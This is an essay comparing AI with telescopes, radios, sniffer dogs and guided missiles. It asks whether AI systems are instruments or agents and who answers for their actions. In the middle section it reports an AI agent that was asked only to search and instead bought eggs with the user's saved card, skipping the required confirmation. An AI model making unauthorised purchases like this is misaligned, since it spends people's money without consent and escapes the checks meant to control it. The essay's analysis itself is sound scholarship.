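# Is AI an Instrument or an Agent? The Comparison with Telescopes, Radios and Guided Missiles, and Who Answers for What AI Does

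## What it means to call AI an instrument

The instrument view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that an AI system is a tool that extends human abilities, as a telescope extends sight. On this view, the system has no purposes of its own and bears no responsibility for what it does. Some philosophers, engineers, courts and government bodies hold this view. The US patent office, for example, describes AI systems as instruments that human inventors use. Opponents reply that some AI systems now pursue goals in a way that no telescope does, so "instrument" misdescribes them.

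The disagreement matters in practice because companies now sell AI agents, which are software systems built on a language model that plan and act over many steps, usually with access to other programs. In March 2026 four UK regulators described the change as "a shift from AI as a tool, to AI as an agent" in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *The Future of Agentic AI*.

### A hotel in the wrong Naples

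*AI Concierge Services* (2026), a note on travel bots by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a hypothetical case. A traveller asks an AI agent to book a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples for the weekend. The agent books one in Naples, Florida, but the traveller's flight goes to Rome, and the hotel gives no refunds.

Something close to this happened in February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* journalist whose account the NZ Herald reprinted, asked Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then went to another site and bought a dozen for $13.19, although Fowler had asked it only to search. Fees and a tip brought the bill to about $31, which Operator charged to a credit card Fowler had saved with the delivery service. OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake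 and fallen short of its safeguards.

The booking agent could be compared to a faulty telescope or a careless employee. If a telescope shows a blurred moon, the fault is in the glass or the focusing, and the astronomer still decides where to look and what to conclude. An employee takes an instruction, fills in what it leaves open, decides what to do and does it. The booking agent filled in what "Naples" left open, which no telescope does. But few people would think of reproaching or penalizing it as they might an employee.

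*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, treats a business as responsible for what its AI agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. This rule establishes whom the regulator will pursue, but not what the agent is. A travel company could accept the rule and still believe that its bot is only an elaborate order form.

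### Four claims in one word

To call the booking agent an instrument is to make four claims about it:

- its purposes come from people;
- it extends a human ability, here the ability to search and buy;
- it is not an agent, where "agent" means something that acts in pursuit of goals (the word alone implies neither consciousness nor responsibility, and the trade name "AI agent" proves nothing either way);
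- responsibility for what it does stays with people.

The claim about responsibility does not follow from the other three. For some familiar things that are not computers, some of the four claims are true and the rest are false.

| | Do its purposes come from people? | Does it extend a human ability? | Is it an agent? | Who answers for harm it does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Yes | Yes, sight | No | Maker or user |
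| Sniffer dog | Partly | Yes, smell | Yes | Handler or owner |
| Company | Yes | Yes, joint work and investment | Philosophers disagree | The company, sometimes its managers too |
| Young child | No | No | Yes | Largely the parents |

People train a dog to search for drugs, but its hunger and its dislike of the vet are its own. The dog plainly pursues goals, yet nobody concludes that its handler is no longer responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), the philosophers Floridi and Sanders use dogs to make a related point: a dog can be the source of a good or bad act, and people can correct or punish it, without anyone holding it morally responsible.

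People set up a company for their own ends, yet it is a legal entity with financial rights and liabilities, a status that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes from moral standing. So a thing is not exempt from being answerable just because its purposes come from others. A defender of the instrument view can reply that a company consists of people and owns money, so suing it is a way of reaching its owners, whereas a booking bot has neither members nor a bank account. That seems right, but it is a new reason for keeping responsibility with people and does not depend on where the bot's purposes came from.

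The example of a child weakens the argument against the instrument view. A four-year-old has purposes of her own, yet adults excuse her for most of what she breaks and hold her parents responsible. Proof that an AI system had goals of its own would not, by itself, make the system even partly responsible for what it does.

### The worry about hidden organisations

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) defends the instrument view with few reservations. Rehak sets a high bar for agency: an agent must have its own intentions, represent the situation internally, be able to act otherwise, decide consciously, and ultimately bear responsibility. Rehak argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, and that output such as ChatGPT's varies because developers deliberately built in a random element. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers or operators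 adjust it, which Rehak takes as a further sign that it is a tool.

The argument reflects a political worry. Rehak argues that talk of AI systems that "act" and "decide" diverts attention from the companies and authorities that program or buy these systems and deploy them for their own ends. The worry has some basis in a case that a passenger brought against Air Canada over a chatbot's wrong advice on fares. According to Skift's *Air Canada Ordered to Pay for Its Chatbot's False Info* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the suggestion. A bioethicist writing in Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* calls this sort of move "responsibility laundering".

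Still, a description can be true even if it is convenient for the wrong people. The worry gives speakers a reason to choose their words carefully, but it is not evidence about what AI systems are.

A company can also use the instrument label to distance itself from what its AI does. Morgan Lewis' lawyers note that a travel platform's terms of use may say that its AI concierge is merely a tool, not an agent, and has no authority to bind the platform. Calling the concierge a tool helps keep the company out of the dispute and may leave the traveller to pay. The lawyers consider such labels relevant but doubt that they answer every question, since the design of the service, the authority the company gave the bot and how the customer confirms a booking may also matter.

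One problem with Rehak's definition of agency is that it includes responsibility, so anything that cannot be responsible, whether a dog or a chatbot, is by definition not an agent. Yet Rehak ends by comparing the use of AI with organisations' use of cement, differential equations and sniffer dogs. Unlike cement and equations, a sniffer dog pursues goals, but its handler is still responsible. This suggests that Rehak could keep the conclusion about responsibility without denying that AI has agency.

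Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take roughly that approach. They argue that AI systems have become too general-purpose and too autonomous to count as mere tools, but that responsibility must stay with people because holding someone responsible depends on penalties that the person minds. Humans' dislike of prison and demotion is permanent and nobody designed it, whereas an operator can edit or delete any aversion a digital system has. Schmitz and Bryson warn of an "ethics sink", which starts from a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. The gap becomes a sink when people hide it by treating the machine as the responsible party. Schmitz and Bryson blame such sinks on the design of the institution and its technology, and think better design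 can avoid them.

Francesca Rossi, who leads AI ethics at IBM, also says in IBM's *The ethicist's rule* that AI is a collaborator and that only the human is accountable. So a person can accept the fourth claim while doubting the third.

### Grades of agency and kinds of responsibility

Much of the quarrel over whether AI systems are agents comes from people using the word at different strengths.

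Minimal agency requires only goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that changes with circumstances to bring about a particular outcome. A thermostat arguably qualifies. Some philosophers require more even at this level. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, require that an agent sustain itself through its own metabolism, as bacteria do. No existing AI system meets this requirement, however well it pursues a goal.

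Intentional agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions that bring about the action. Philosophers disagree about how to tell whether something has them. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to speak of a thing's beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and on that test there is no obvious obstacle to AI systems having intentional agency. Most philosophers who explain action by mental states also require the right internal states, ones that represent the world, and it is far from obvious whether AI systems have these. Two people could therefore watch an AI agent buy eggs and disagree about its intentions only because they apply different tests.

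Moral agency is the capacity to be responsible for one's actions and to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers usually say it requires knowledge of the world, control over what one does, and the ability to act on reasons and reflect on them. Some add the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Hardly anyone thinks current AI systems are moral agents. Deborah Johnson, for example, argues that they are not because a computer's purposes come from its designers and users.

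"Responsible" also has several meanings. Frost is causally responsible for a burst pipe, which means only that it made the pipe burst. Moral responsibility makes blame or praise appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of it require that the person had some control over the outcome, could know what might follow, and chose freely. Legal responsibility is whatever a statute, contract or court assigns, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

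In the Naples case, the agent was causally responsible for the Florida booking. Moral responsibility is harder to assign. The traveller wrote an ambiguous request, and the platform may have lacked a confirmation screen. Three different companies may have developed the bot, operated it and handled the payments, and possibly none of them could have foreseen this error. Legal responsibility must still be assigned, because someone has to pay for the room.

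### Writing a program and training one

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If a booking site shows only refundable rooms, someone wrote a line of code that filters out the rest, and a colleague can find that line, read it and change it.

Nobody writes a language model's rules in this way. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a probability for every possible next word (or fragment of a word). The numbers start out random. Engineers then run a program that feeds the model text from an enormous collection and compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. It is about 0.7 if the model gave the word a one-in-two chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program shifts the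 numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and does this a huge number of times. To write, the finished model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process.

In further training, people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. They can also have the model attempt tasks and reward success, which is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this method in building the model behind Operator, which it trained to use the buttons, menus and text fields on a screen, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*.

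Such a model becomes an AI agent when an ordinary program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model the user's request and information about the current situation. The model outputs an instruction, such as to click here or type this. The program carries it out and sends back the new situation. This repeats until the task ends or the model outputs a request for help. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, Operator worked from screenshots and could use mouse and keyboard actions. It handed control back to the user when it got stuck.

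An AI agent therefore combines written rules with behaviour learned in training, and it matters which of the two a safeguard relies on. OpenAI intended Operator to ask the user before any purchase. After the egg purchase, the company said it was still examining why Operator occasionally failed to ask. Engineers can look up a line of code, so this suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on what the model had learned to do. In the flight booking described in The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, by contrast, the customer approved a specific flight and fare, and the payment system checked the transaction against that approval. If the details had not matched, the payment would not have gone ahead, whatever the agent had tried to do.

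This complicates one of Rehak's central premises, that the results of all AI systems are primarily the results of design decisions. The premise is true in a strong sense for the line that filters out non-refundable rooms, because somebody decided on exactly that behaviour. It is true in a weaker sense for a trained model, because people chose the data, the scoring and when to release it, but then had to find out by testing what they had made. One of the main points in dispute is whether this weaker sense is enough to say that the system's purposes come from people.

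### What different kinds of evidence can show

Comparisons with telescopes and missiles, and philosophical arguments about purpose, can show which of the four claims depend on which others. To learn how a given system behaves, someone has to change the circumstances and see whether the system finds another way to the same outcome. Such experiments provide fairly direct evidence about minimal agency. They provide evidence about intentional agency only when combined with a theory of what beliefs and intentions are, and no experiment can measure who deserves blame.

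Incidents with deployed systems show what happens when real money and real accounts are at stake, including acts that nobody requested. But the records of these incidents tend to be incomplete. Fowler could reconstruct only some of what Operator did, and the reason for the purchase remained unclear.

Moral theory addresses who ought to answer for a harm, but the facts about the machine have to come from elsewhere. Law is excellent evidence of who is held liable but poor evidence of what AI systems are, since legislators gave companies liabilities without first deciding whether companies have minds. Studies of how people assign blame can't settle who deserves it, because people may blame the wrong party. But they can test Rehak's worry that people will blame the organisation behind an AI system less when they hear the system described as an agent.

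## The comparison with telescopes and radios

A telescope gathers more light than the eye and magnifies the image, so it shows points that are too faint or too close together to make out unaided. In January 1610 Galileo pointed one at Jupiter and saw small stars in a line beside the planet. Over several nights the stars changed places but stayed near Jupiter, and Galileo concluded that they were moons. The telescope produced the image, but Galileo chose where to look, kept the record and drew the conclusion, and anyone who doubted him could look for themselves.

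Unlike a telescope, a radio delivers a message that already has an author. Someone speaks in a studio, a transmitter encodes the sound in a radio wave, and the listener's radio turns the wave back into sound. If a news bulletin is false, listeners complain to the station, because the radio could at most have added some static.

An AI system resembles a telescope if it carries information from an object to a person who interprets the information, and a radio if it delivers a message that someone else composed.

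### A classifier, a chatbot and an agent

A program that sorts photographs of moles into "probably harmless" and "see a doctor" is like a telescope in that its output depends on what is in front of it. But the patient receives a verdict instead of a picture, so the program does part of the interpreting that Galileo did himself. The program can still be an instrument, since a smoke alarm also delivers a verdict and nobody thinks it has purposes of its own. The telescope is an unusually favourable example for the instrument view because its user does all of the judging.

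A chatbot is closer to a radio, except that it is hard to say who composed the message. If a job applicant asks a chatbot for a cover letter, neither the applicant nor anyone at the company that runs the chatbot writes it, and its phrasing derives from a great many letters by other people. A comparable radio would blend ten thousand broadcasts into a talk that none of the speakers gave. A listener who noticed a mistake in that talk would have no broadcaster to contact and would probably complain to the radio's manufacturer, which nobody does about the news on an ordinary radio.

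An AI agent that works alone for hours fits neither comparison well. Most of its output goes to other programs, and each output affects what it receives next. If one search finds nothing, the agent tries another. The nearest astronomical equivalent is an automated survey telescope, which photographs the sky all night while software flags anything that has moved. Astronomers decided in advance which parts of the sky to photograph and what counts as having moved, but nobody planned for Operator to buy Geoffrey Fowler's eggs from a second shop. Operator also acted on the world it was searching, whereas a telescope doesn't affect what it observes.

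### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, takes the idea that tools extend the mind further, arguing that some objects outside the skull are literally part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. They think a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside it.

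Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets three conditions that not every reference book meets. He always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can easily get at its contents. He trusts what he reads there automatically, as Inga trusts her memory. Clark and Chalmers are less confident about a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier and wrote it down because he had accepted it.

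Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the thesis's best-known critics, object that a close connection to a thinking process does not make something part of that process. Otto's notebook affects what he thinks, but so does his breakfast, which is not part of his thinking. Defenders answer that the notebook, unlike breakfast, stores an address that guides his walk. The instrument view is compatible with either position, since a notebook has no purposes whether it is Otto's tool or a part of Otto.

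An unsupervised AI agent meets these conditions much less well than the notebook does. A traveller might leave an agent running overnight to rearrange a cancelled trip. The agent may be constantly available, since it is on the traveller's phone. Access is harder, because the traveller can read the final booking in the morning, but the steps that led to it are in a long log and happened while the traveller was asleep. The traveller trusts the agent only in the sense of not checking it, whereas Otto reads an entry and then acts on it himself. The fourth condition fails completely, because the traveller never accepted the new hotel at any earlier time.

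The thesis also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to use it to keep companies responsible, because it can turn an AI system's mistakes into the customer's own. If Operator had been part of Fowler's mind, the egg purchase would have been something Fowler did, like an absent-minded click. That seems wrong, and OpenAI accepted that the mistake was Operator's. Rehak, who worries that talk of AI agency hides the organisations behind AI systems, should worry at least as much about this thesis.

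### AI extenders

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold apply the thesis to AI in *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender, roughly, as something outside a person that is coupled to the person's thinking and improves it, with the improvement disappearing if the thing is removed. They put AI extenders in the middle of a range that runs from systems that work separately from people, with only a loose connection to them, to skills that a person has absorbed so fully that the tool is no longer necessary. For example, someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus can do sums by imagining the beads.

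Hernández-Orallo and Vold write mainly about the large amount of AI that does not work autonomously, and for this their account seems right. If an earpiece that translates speech fails in the middle of a conversation, the wearer stops understanding. If we reverse the test and remove the person, the earpiece has nobody to help, but the overnight agent carries on booking. The agent is therefore near the separate end of the range, where they would not call it an extender.

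A human interpreter also satisfies the definition, since the listener stops understanding when the interpreter leaves. So an AI extender, like the sniffer dog, could also be an agent. Hernández-Orallo and Vold can accept this because they are asking how AI affects human thinking.

Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which argues that people have always thought with the help of outside resources and that fears about AI repeat old fears about writing. In one of his examples, human players of the board game Go began making more original moves after programs surpassed them, and were not merely copying the programs. He also argues that people need to get better at judging when to trust AI systems.

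That advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the Otto example. Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he trusted it automatically, and a person who follows Clark's advice will not trust a chatbot that way. Clark could reply that people also learn when to distrust their own memories, and that checking can itself become automatic. This reply works for someone who reads an answer and weighs it, but it helps less with an agent that makes mistaken purchases before anyone has read its output.

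### Libraries, markets and card catalogues

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with institutions and media instead of devices. It argues that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. Writing and print do this by storing what people wrote, and markets do it by compressing what people know into prices. A price reflects many facts about mines, harvests and customers that no buyer could learn, but it leaves out nearly all the detail. On this account, a large model makes a similarly incomplete summary of an enormous body of text and lets people condense the material, combine it or put it into another style.

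Farrell and colleagues' account explains the chatbot's cover letter better than the radio comparison does. The radio comparison requires a single author, and the letter doesn't have one. Farrell and colleagues say the applicant is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

They argue that large models are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, and that making the models bigger will not change this. They say that people and other animals can perceive a changing world and act on it, build and revise models of it, and come up with new goals. They suggest that people see agents in chatbots for the same reason they enjoy Peter Rabbit, because stories with characters are a good way to pass on information. But they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not become an agent, and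 mention robotics as a field where people are trying to build one.

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi restated the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, where they said that thinking of large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a "category error". They emphasise that a language model creates a relation between its users and the people who wrote its training text, though users have the illusion of dealing with the machine alone. With enough access to the model and the text, researchers can trace an output back to particular sources.

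All this is persuasive about language models as stores of human culture, but less so about AI agents. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues contrasted large models with "more agentive systems", but an AI agent built on a large model is both.

In some recent research, AI agents have also tested ideas and discarded those that failed, which a card catalogue does not do. This looks more like the revising of models that Farrell and colleagues reserve for people and animals. The AI company Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of its model Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day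 and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself as subagents, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known values.

Farrell and colleagues could reply that they themselves propose building "society-like" groups of models that debate one another, which a team of 60 subagents resembles. They could add that Sumner supplied the goal, and that their standard for an agent included new goals. But in the markets and bureaucracies they compare AI to, people do the buying, filing and deciding, and they say themselves that such technologies would have no effect without the capacities of individual people. A market is clearly not an agent in its own right because the agents are the people who take part in it. That reason no longer applies when the members of the "society" are copies of one model.

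Even if the comparison is correct, it offers little reassurance to anyone who wants responsibility to stay with identifiable people. Markets and bureaucracies are the standard examples of arrangements in which people are harmed and everyone involved blames someone else. Farrell and Shalizi describe how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't need to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with poor so that the blend just qualified for a more profitable grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. When societies dealt with such problems, they did so by creating institutions such as libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulators, and Farrell and colleagues stress that this took sustained effort. If AI is a technology of this kind, that is a reason to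 expect it to require similar effort.

### A tool like writing

In 2024, the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris called AI a tool like writing. He is known for a theory of documents in which a debt or a marriage exists because people have recorded it somewhere, so he already sees writing as a tool that does a great deal. A written contract can bind people for decades after everyone who signed it has forgotten the terms, even though the contract has no aims.

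A tool can have large effects without being an agent, as writing did when it changed law, religion and government. The comparison can therefore be used to rebut one common argument against the instrument view, that AI's effects are too large for a mere tool.

The best objection to comparing AI with writing draws on Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent but only repeat themselves when a reader questions them. A chatbot gives a new answer to each question. An AI agent differs from writing even more, because a written instruction does nothing until a reader carries it out, whereas an ordinary program carries out the text an agent's model produces without a reader. Ferraris could rightly point out that computer programs have always been texts that run without a reader, but programmers wrote those texts, while in Operator's case the model composed the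 instruction to buy.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Mathematics is a hard case for all these comparisons. In 3-SAT, a problem in computer science, the task is to find out whether some setting of on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so 30 switches give about a billion and 60 give about a billion billion. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of n. If they are right, better methods could lower the fraction but not bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

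In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, set out, the running time is 2 raised to the power of about n × log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Divided by n, that exponent does shrink towards zero. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's paper, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", says that its internal model found the core of the method on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

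*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm turns the problem into one large sum over a network in which every node is connected to every other. The connections test whether two strings of bits are equal. The algorithm rewrites a product of these tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the rewriting on the smaller network. Each added level reduces the computation per bit by a constant factor.

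A defender of the telescope comparison can point out that people set the problem. Impagliazzo and Paturi posed it, other researchers made it important, and Anthropic built and ran the model. "No human input" describes only the search. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the model is an instrument. Impagliazzo and Paturi set the problem for everyone in their field, and nobody would call a graduate student who solved it their instrument. The defender needs to add that the student could have chosen another problem and the model could not. That is an argument about where purposes come from, and the comparison with telescopes doesn't support it.

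The training data also came from people, as a student's education does. So, clearly, did some parts of the algorithm. To cover all 3-SAT problems, it relies on sparsification, a way of splitting a crowded list of conditions into many sparser lists, which Impagliazzo and Paturi developed with Francis Zane. Farrell and colleagues predicted that large models might reveal unexpected connections between pieces of human knowledge, and the 3-SAT result could be a spectacular example. Their account fits the result better here than the telescope comparison does. Their warning that models are least accurate in situations that are rare in the data or entirely new fits less well, because nobody had written down a method this fast and many researchers believed that none existed.

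The defender's most promising reply is that the new algorithm, like Galileo's telescope, needs someone to understand what it shows. It needs this more than most discoveries because it has no practical use. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's original version beats the best known methods for general 3-SAT only above roughly 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion switches, and lowers that threshold to about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. The observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The algorithm matters only for what people can learn from it about the limits of computation, and they have been working that out. Brunner and colleagues, a group at MIT, showed that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold almost unchanged if researchers assume a slightly weaker one from 1990.

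This shows that people are the audience for the discovery, but not that they made it or even did all the checking. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's statement that AI models wrote its computer-checkable proof and that "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. AI models also compared that proof with the printed version. The telescope let a person see Jupiter's moons, and that person did the reasoning. For 3-SAT, people asked the question and are now interpreting the answer, but the reasoning in between happened in the machine.

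Paturi and Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis, disagree about how to describe this. In an AFP interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi advises students to "learn to use these tools while developing their own judgment". Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. He says that until now the same researchers have mostly done both the solving and the explaining, and he expects AI to take over much of the solving. Paturi's word "tools" fits work that researchers still direct, but not a search that ran without them.

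Both arrangements exist, sometimes with closely related models. Majdoddin wrote the analysis of Anthropic's algorithm with Claude, which searched the literature, developed proofs, ran calculations and drafted text. Majdoddin chose the questions and the direction, decided on every statement, and "takes full responsibility for the content". Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "extender" fits that use of Claude well but fits the October 16 search badly. Whether something is an extender depends partly on how people use it, so a verdict on "AI", or even on "Claude", would be too general. Majdoddin is responsible for the paper whether or not Claude counts as an extender, because Majdoddin directed the work and put a name to it. The same would be true if a human assistant had drafted the proofs. Who deserves authorship, or a patent, is a separate dispute with its own rules.

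## The comparison with guided missiles

A telescope stays where the astronomer points it, and a radio plays whatever the station broadcasts, but a guided missile changes course on its own when its target moves. Yet people designed, bought and fired the missile, so it is as clearly an instrument as anything is. This makes it the hardest of the three comparisons. People who think AI systems are instruments have to explain how a tool can correct its own errors, while those who think they are agents have to explain why a machine that does so is more than a sophisticated missile.

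### How a torpedo corrects its course

A homing torpedo, in effect an underwater guided missile, has microphones that pick up the noise of a ship's propellers. If the noise comes from the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that the gap between the machine's present state and a target state causes the machine to act in a way that reduces the gap.

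Suppose a torpedo is heading 10 degrees to one side of a stationary ship, and each correction removes half of the remaining error. (This ignores the way the angle changes as the torpedo gets closer.) The error falls from 10 degrees to 5, then to 2.5, and the seventh correction brings it below a tenth of a degree. An unguided shell fired 10 degrees off gets no corrections, and misses a ship 1,000 metres away by about 175 metres.

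The torpedo also corrects for disturbances that nobody foresaw. If it is 2.5 degrees off course and a current knocks it off by another 4, the error rises to 6.5 degrees, and the next two corrections reduce it to 3.25 and then to about 1.6.

Corrections that are too strong can make the torpedo miss. If the torpedo turns through k times the error, the new error is (1 − k) times the old one. Halving the error is the case where k is 0.5. If k is 1.5, the error goes 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, so the torpedo weaves but still reaches the ship. A minus sign means the error is toward the other side of the ship. If k is 2.5, the error goes 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, and the torpedo swings wider until it misses. In this simple model, the corrections succeed only if k is between 0 and 2.

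*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes this failure in a machine that chases a moving light, and a very similar one in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further from side to side as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in deliberate movement.

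A moving target adds another difficulty. If the ship's direction from the torpedo shifts by 3 degrees after each correction, the errors run 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and settle at 6. At that point, each correction removes 3 degrees and the ship's movement adds them back. A machine that estimates where the ship is going can do better. A cat does this when it runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

### Why a torpedo and not a gun

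Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), a shell could take 20 seconds to climb, and by then its target might be two miles further on. The device was not a success, but Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (1994) recounts how Wiener came to see it as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the gunner's, and eventually of much of the human nervous system.

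The 1943 paper sorts all behaviour through a series of divisions, based only on how a thing and its surroundings change each other and not on what the thing is made of. Behaviour is passive if its energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone, and active if the energy comes from the thing itself. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Otherwise it is random. Purposeful behaviour is then divided by whether it uses feedback while under way. A frog's strike at a fly does not, as it is probably over before a signal from the eye could alter it. Behaviour with feedback is either predictive, like the cat's, or non-predictive, like that of an amoeba, which merely follows whatever attracts it.

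Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the idea that all machines are purposeful. People design a roulette wheel to have no goal. They design a clock for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final position. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it works the same way when someone fires it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is "intrinsically purposeful".

The paper offers little argument for this last claim. Rózsahegyi (1969) offers more in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the idea that machines have inner goals. If someone who knows nothing about guns pulls a trigger by accident, the gun works as it always does, whether or not the bullet hits anything, so we can explain the gun without studying the target. But when a target comes within range of a torpedo's sensors, the torpedo's whole operation changes,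 and an explanation of its path has to mention the target.

That seems right, but it supports the boundary only where there is feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues also call a machine purposeful if someone has set it to hit a shining object, even though it cannot detect light. Such a machine is hard to distinguish from a gun that someone has aimed. The useful part of their classification covers machines like the torpedo, which correct their course as they go.

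"Intrinsically" is also easy to misread. In the 1943 paper it means that the goal shows up in the machine's behavior, not that the goal originated with the machine. A torpedo could be intrinsically purposeful in this sense and still have only a derived purpose, one it has because someone designed it or uses it for that end.

### Richard Taylor's objections

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that, under the paper's definition of behaviour, a motionless object behaves whenever other things move around it. He was right, but this does little to weaken the paper, because the paper's first division of behaviour excludes objects that supply no energy, such as a motionless rock.

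Another of Taylor's examples, which Malapi-Nelson describes, is a torpedo that a ship tows by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope will eventually bring the torpedo to the ship, and straightens its path whenever it drifts. Taylor took this to show that a "teleological" machine, the paper's term for one whose purpose works through feedback, could be something trivial. Malapi-Nelson finds the criticism solid, but the 1943 classification already excludes this example, because the ship's engine provides the energy and the towed torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive. A homing torpedo moves under its own power, and the sound of a propeller only alters what its motor and rudder do.

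Taylor's better objection was that nobody can identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on what people want from it. A torpedo's run may end in a collision, an explosion or an empty fuel tank, and the phrase "final condition" fits all three. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950) that the designer's aims were irrelevant. According to Rózsahegyi, they said that the goal of a sound-following torpedo is the source of the sound, and that the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit.

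An experimenter could check such statements, without asking anyone what the machine is for, by disturbing it and seeing what it corrects. A torpedo corrects its heading but does nothing about a damp detonator, so its goal has to do with direction and not with explosions. A goal identified this way is modest, though. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw German homing torpedoes away from their propellers. A torpedo that hit a noisemaker had steered correctly but was useless to the crew that fired it. Rosenblueth and Wiener were right that a machine can have a goal that observers can find in its behaviour, but this goal is not the same as the purpose people have for the machine, as Taylor argued.

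The American philosopher Israel Scheffler found a further difficulty, which Rózsahegyi discusses. On the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide the machine. A collision that hasn't happened yet can't send signals, so the goal must be the ship instead. Rózsahegyi answers that the goal is a relation between the machine and the ship. The same lamp can attract one light-sensitive machine and repel another, so the lamp alone doesn't explain what either machine is doing. The machine's construction determines whether it approaches or retreats, and people are responsible for the construction. In Rózsahegyi's view, explaining the machine's goal therefore leads back to human aims, even though human aims alone cannot distinguish a torpedo from a hunting rifle.

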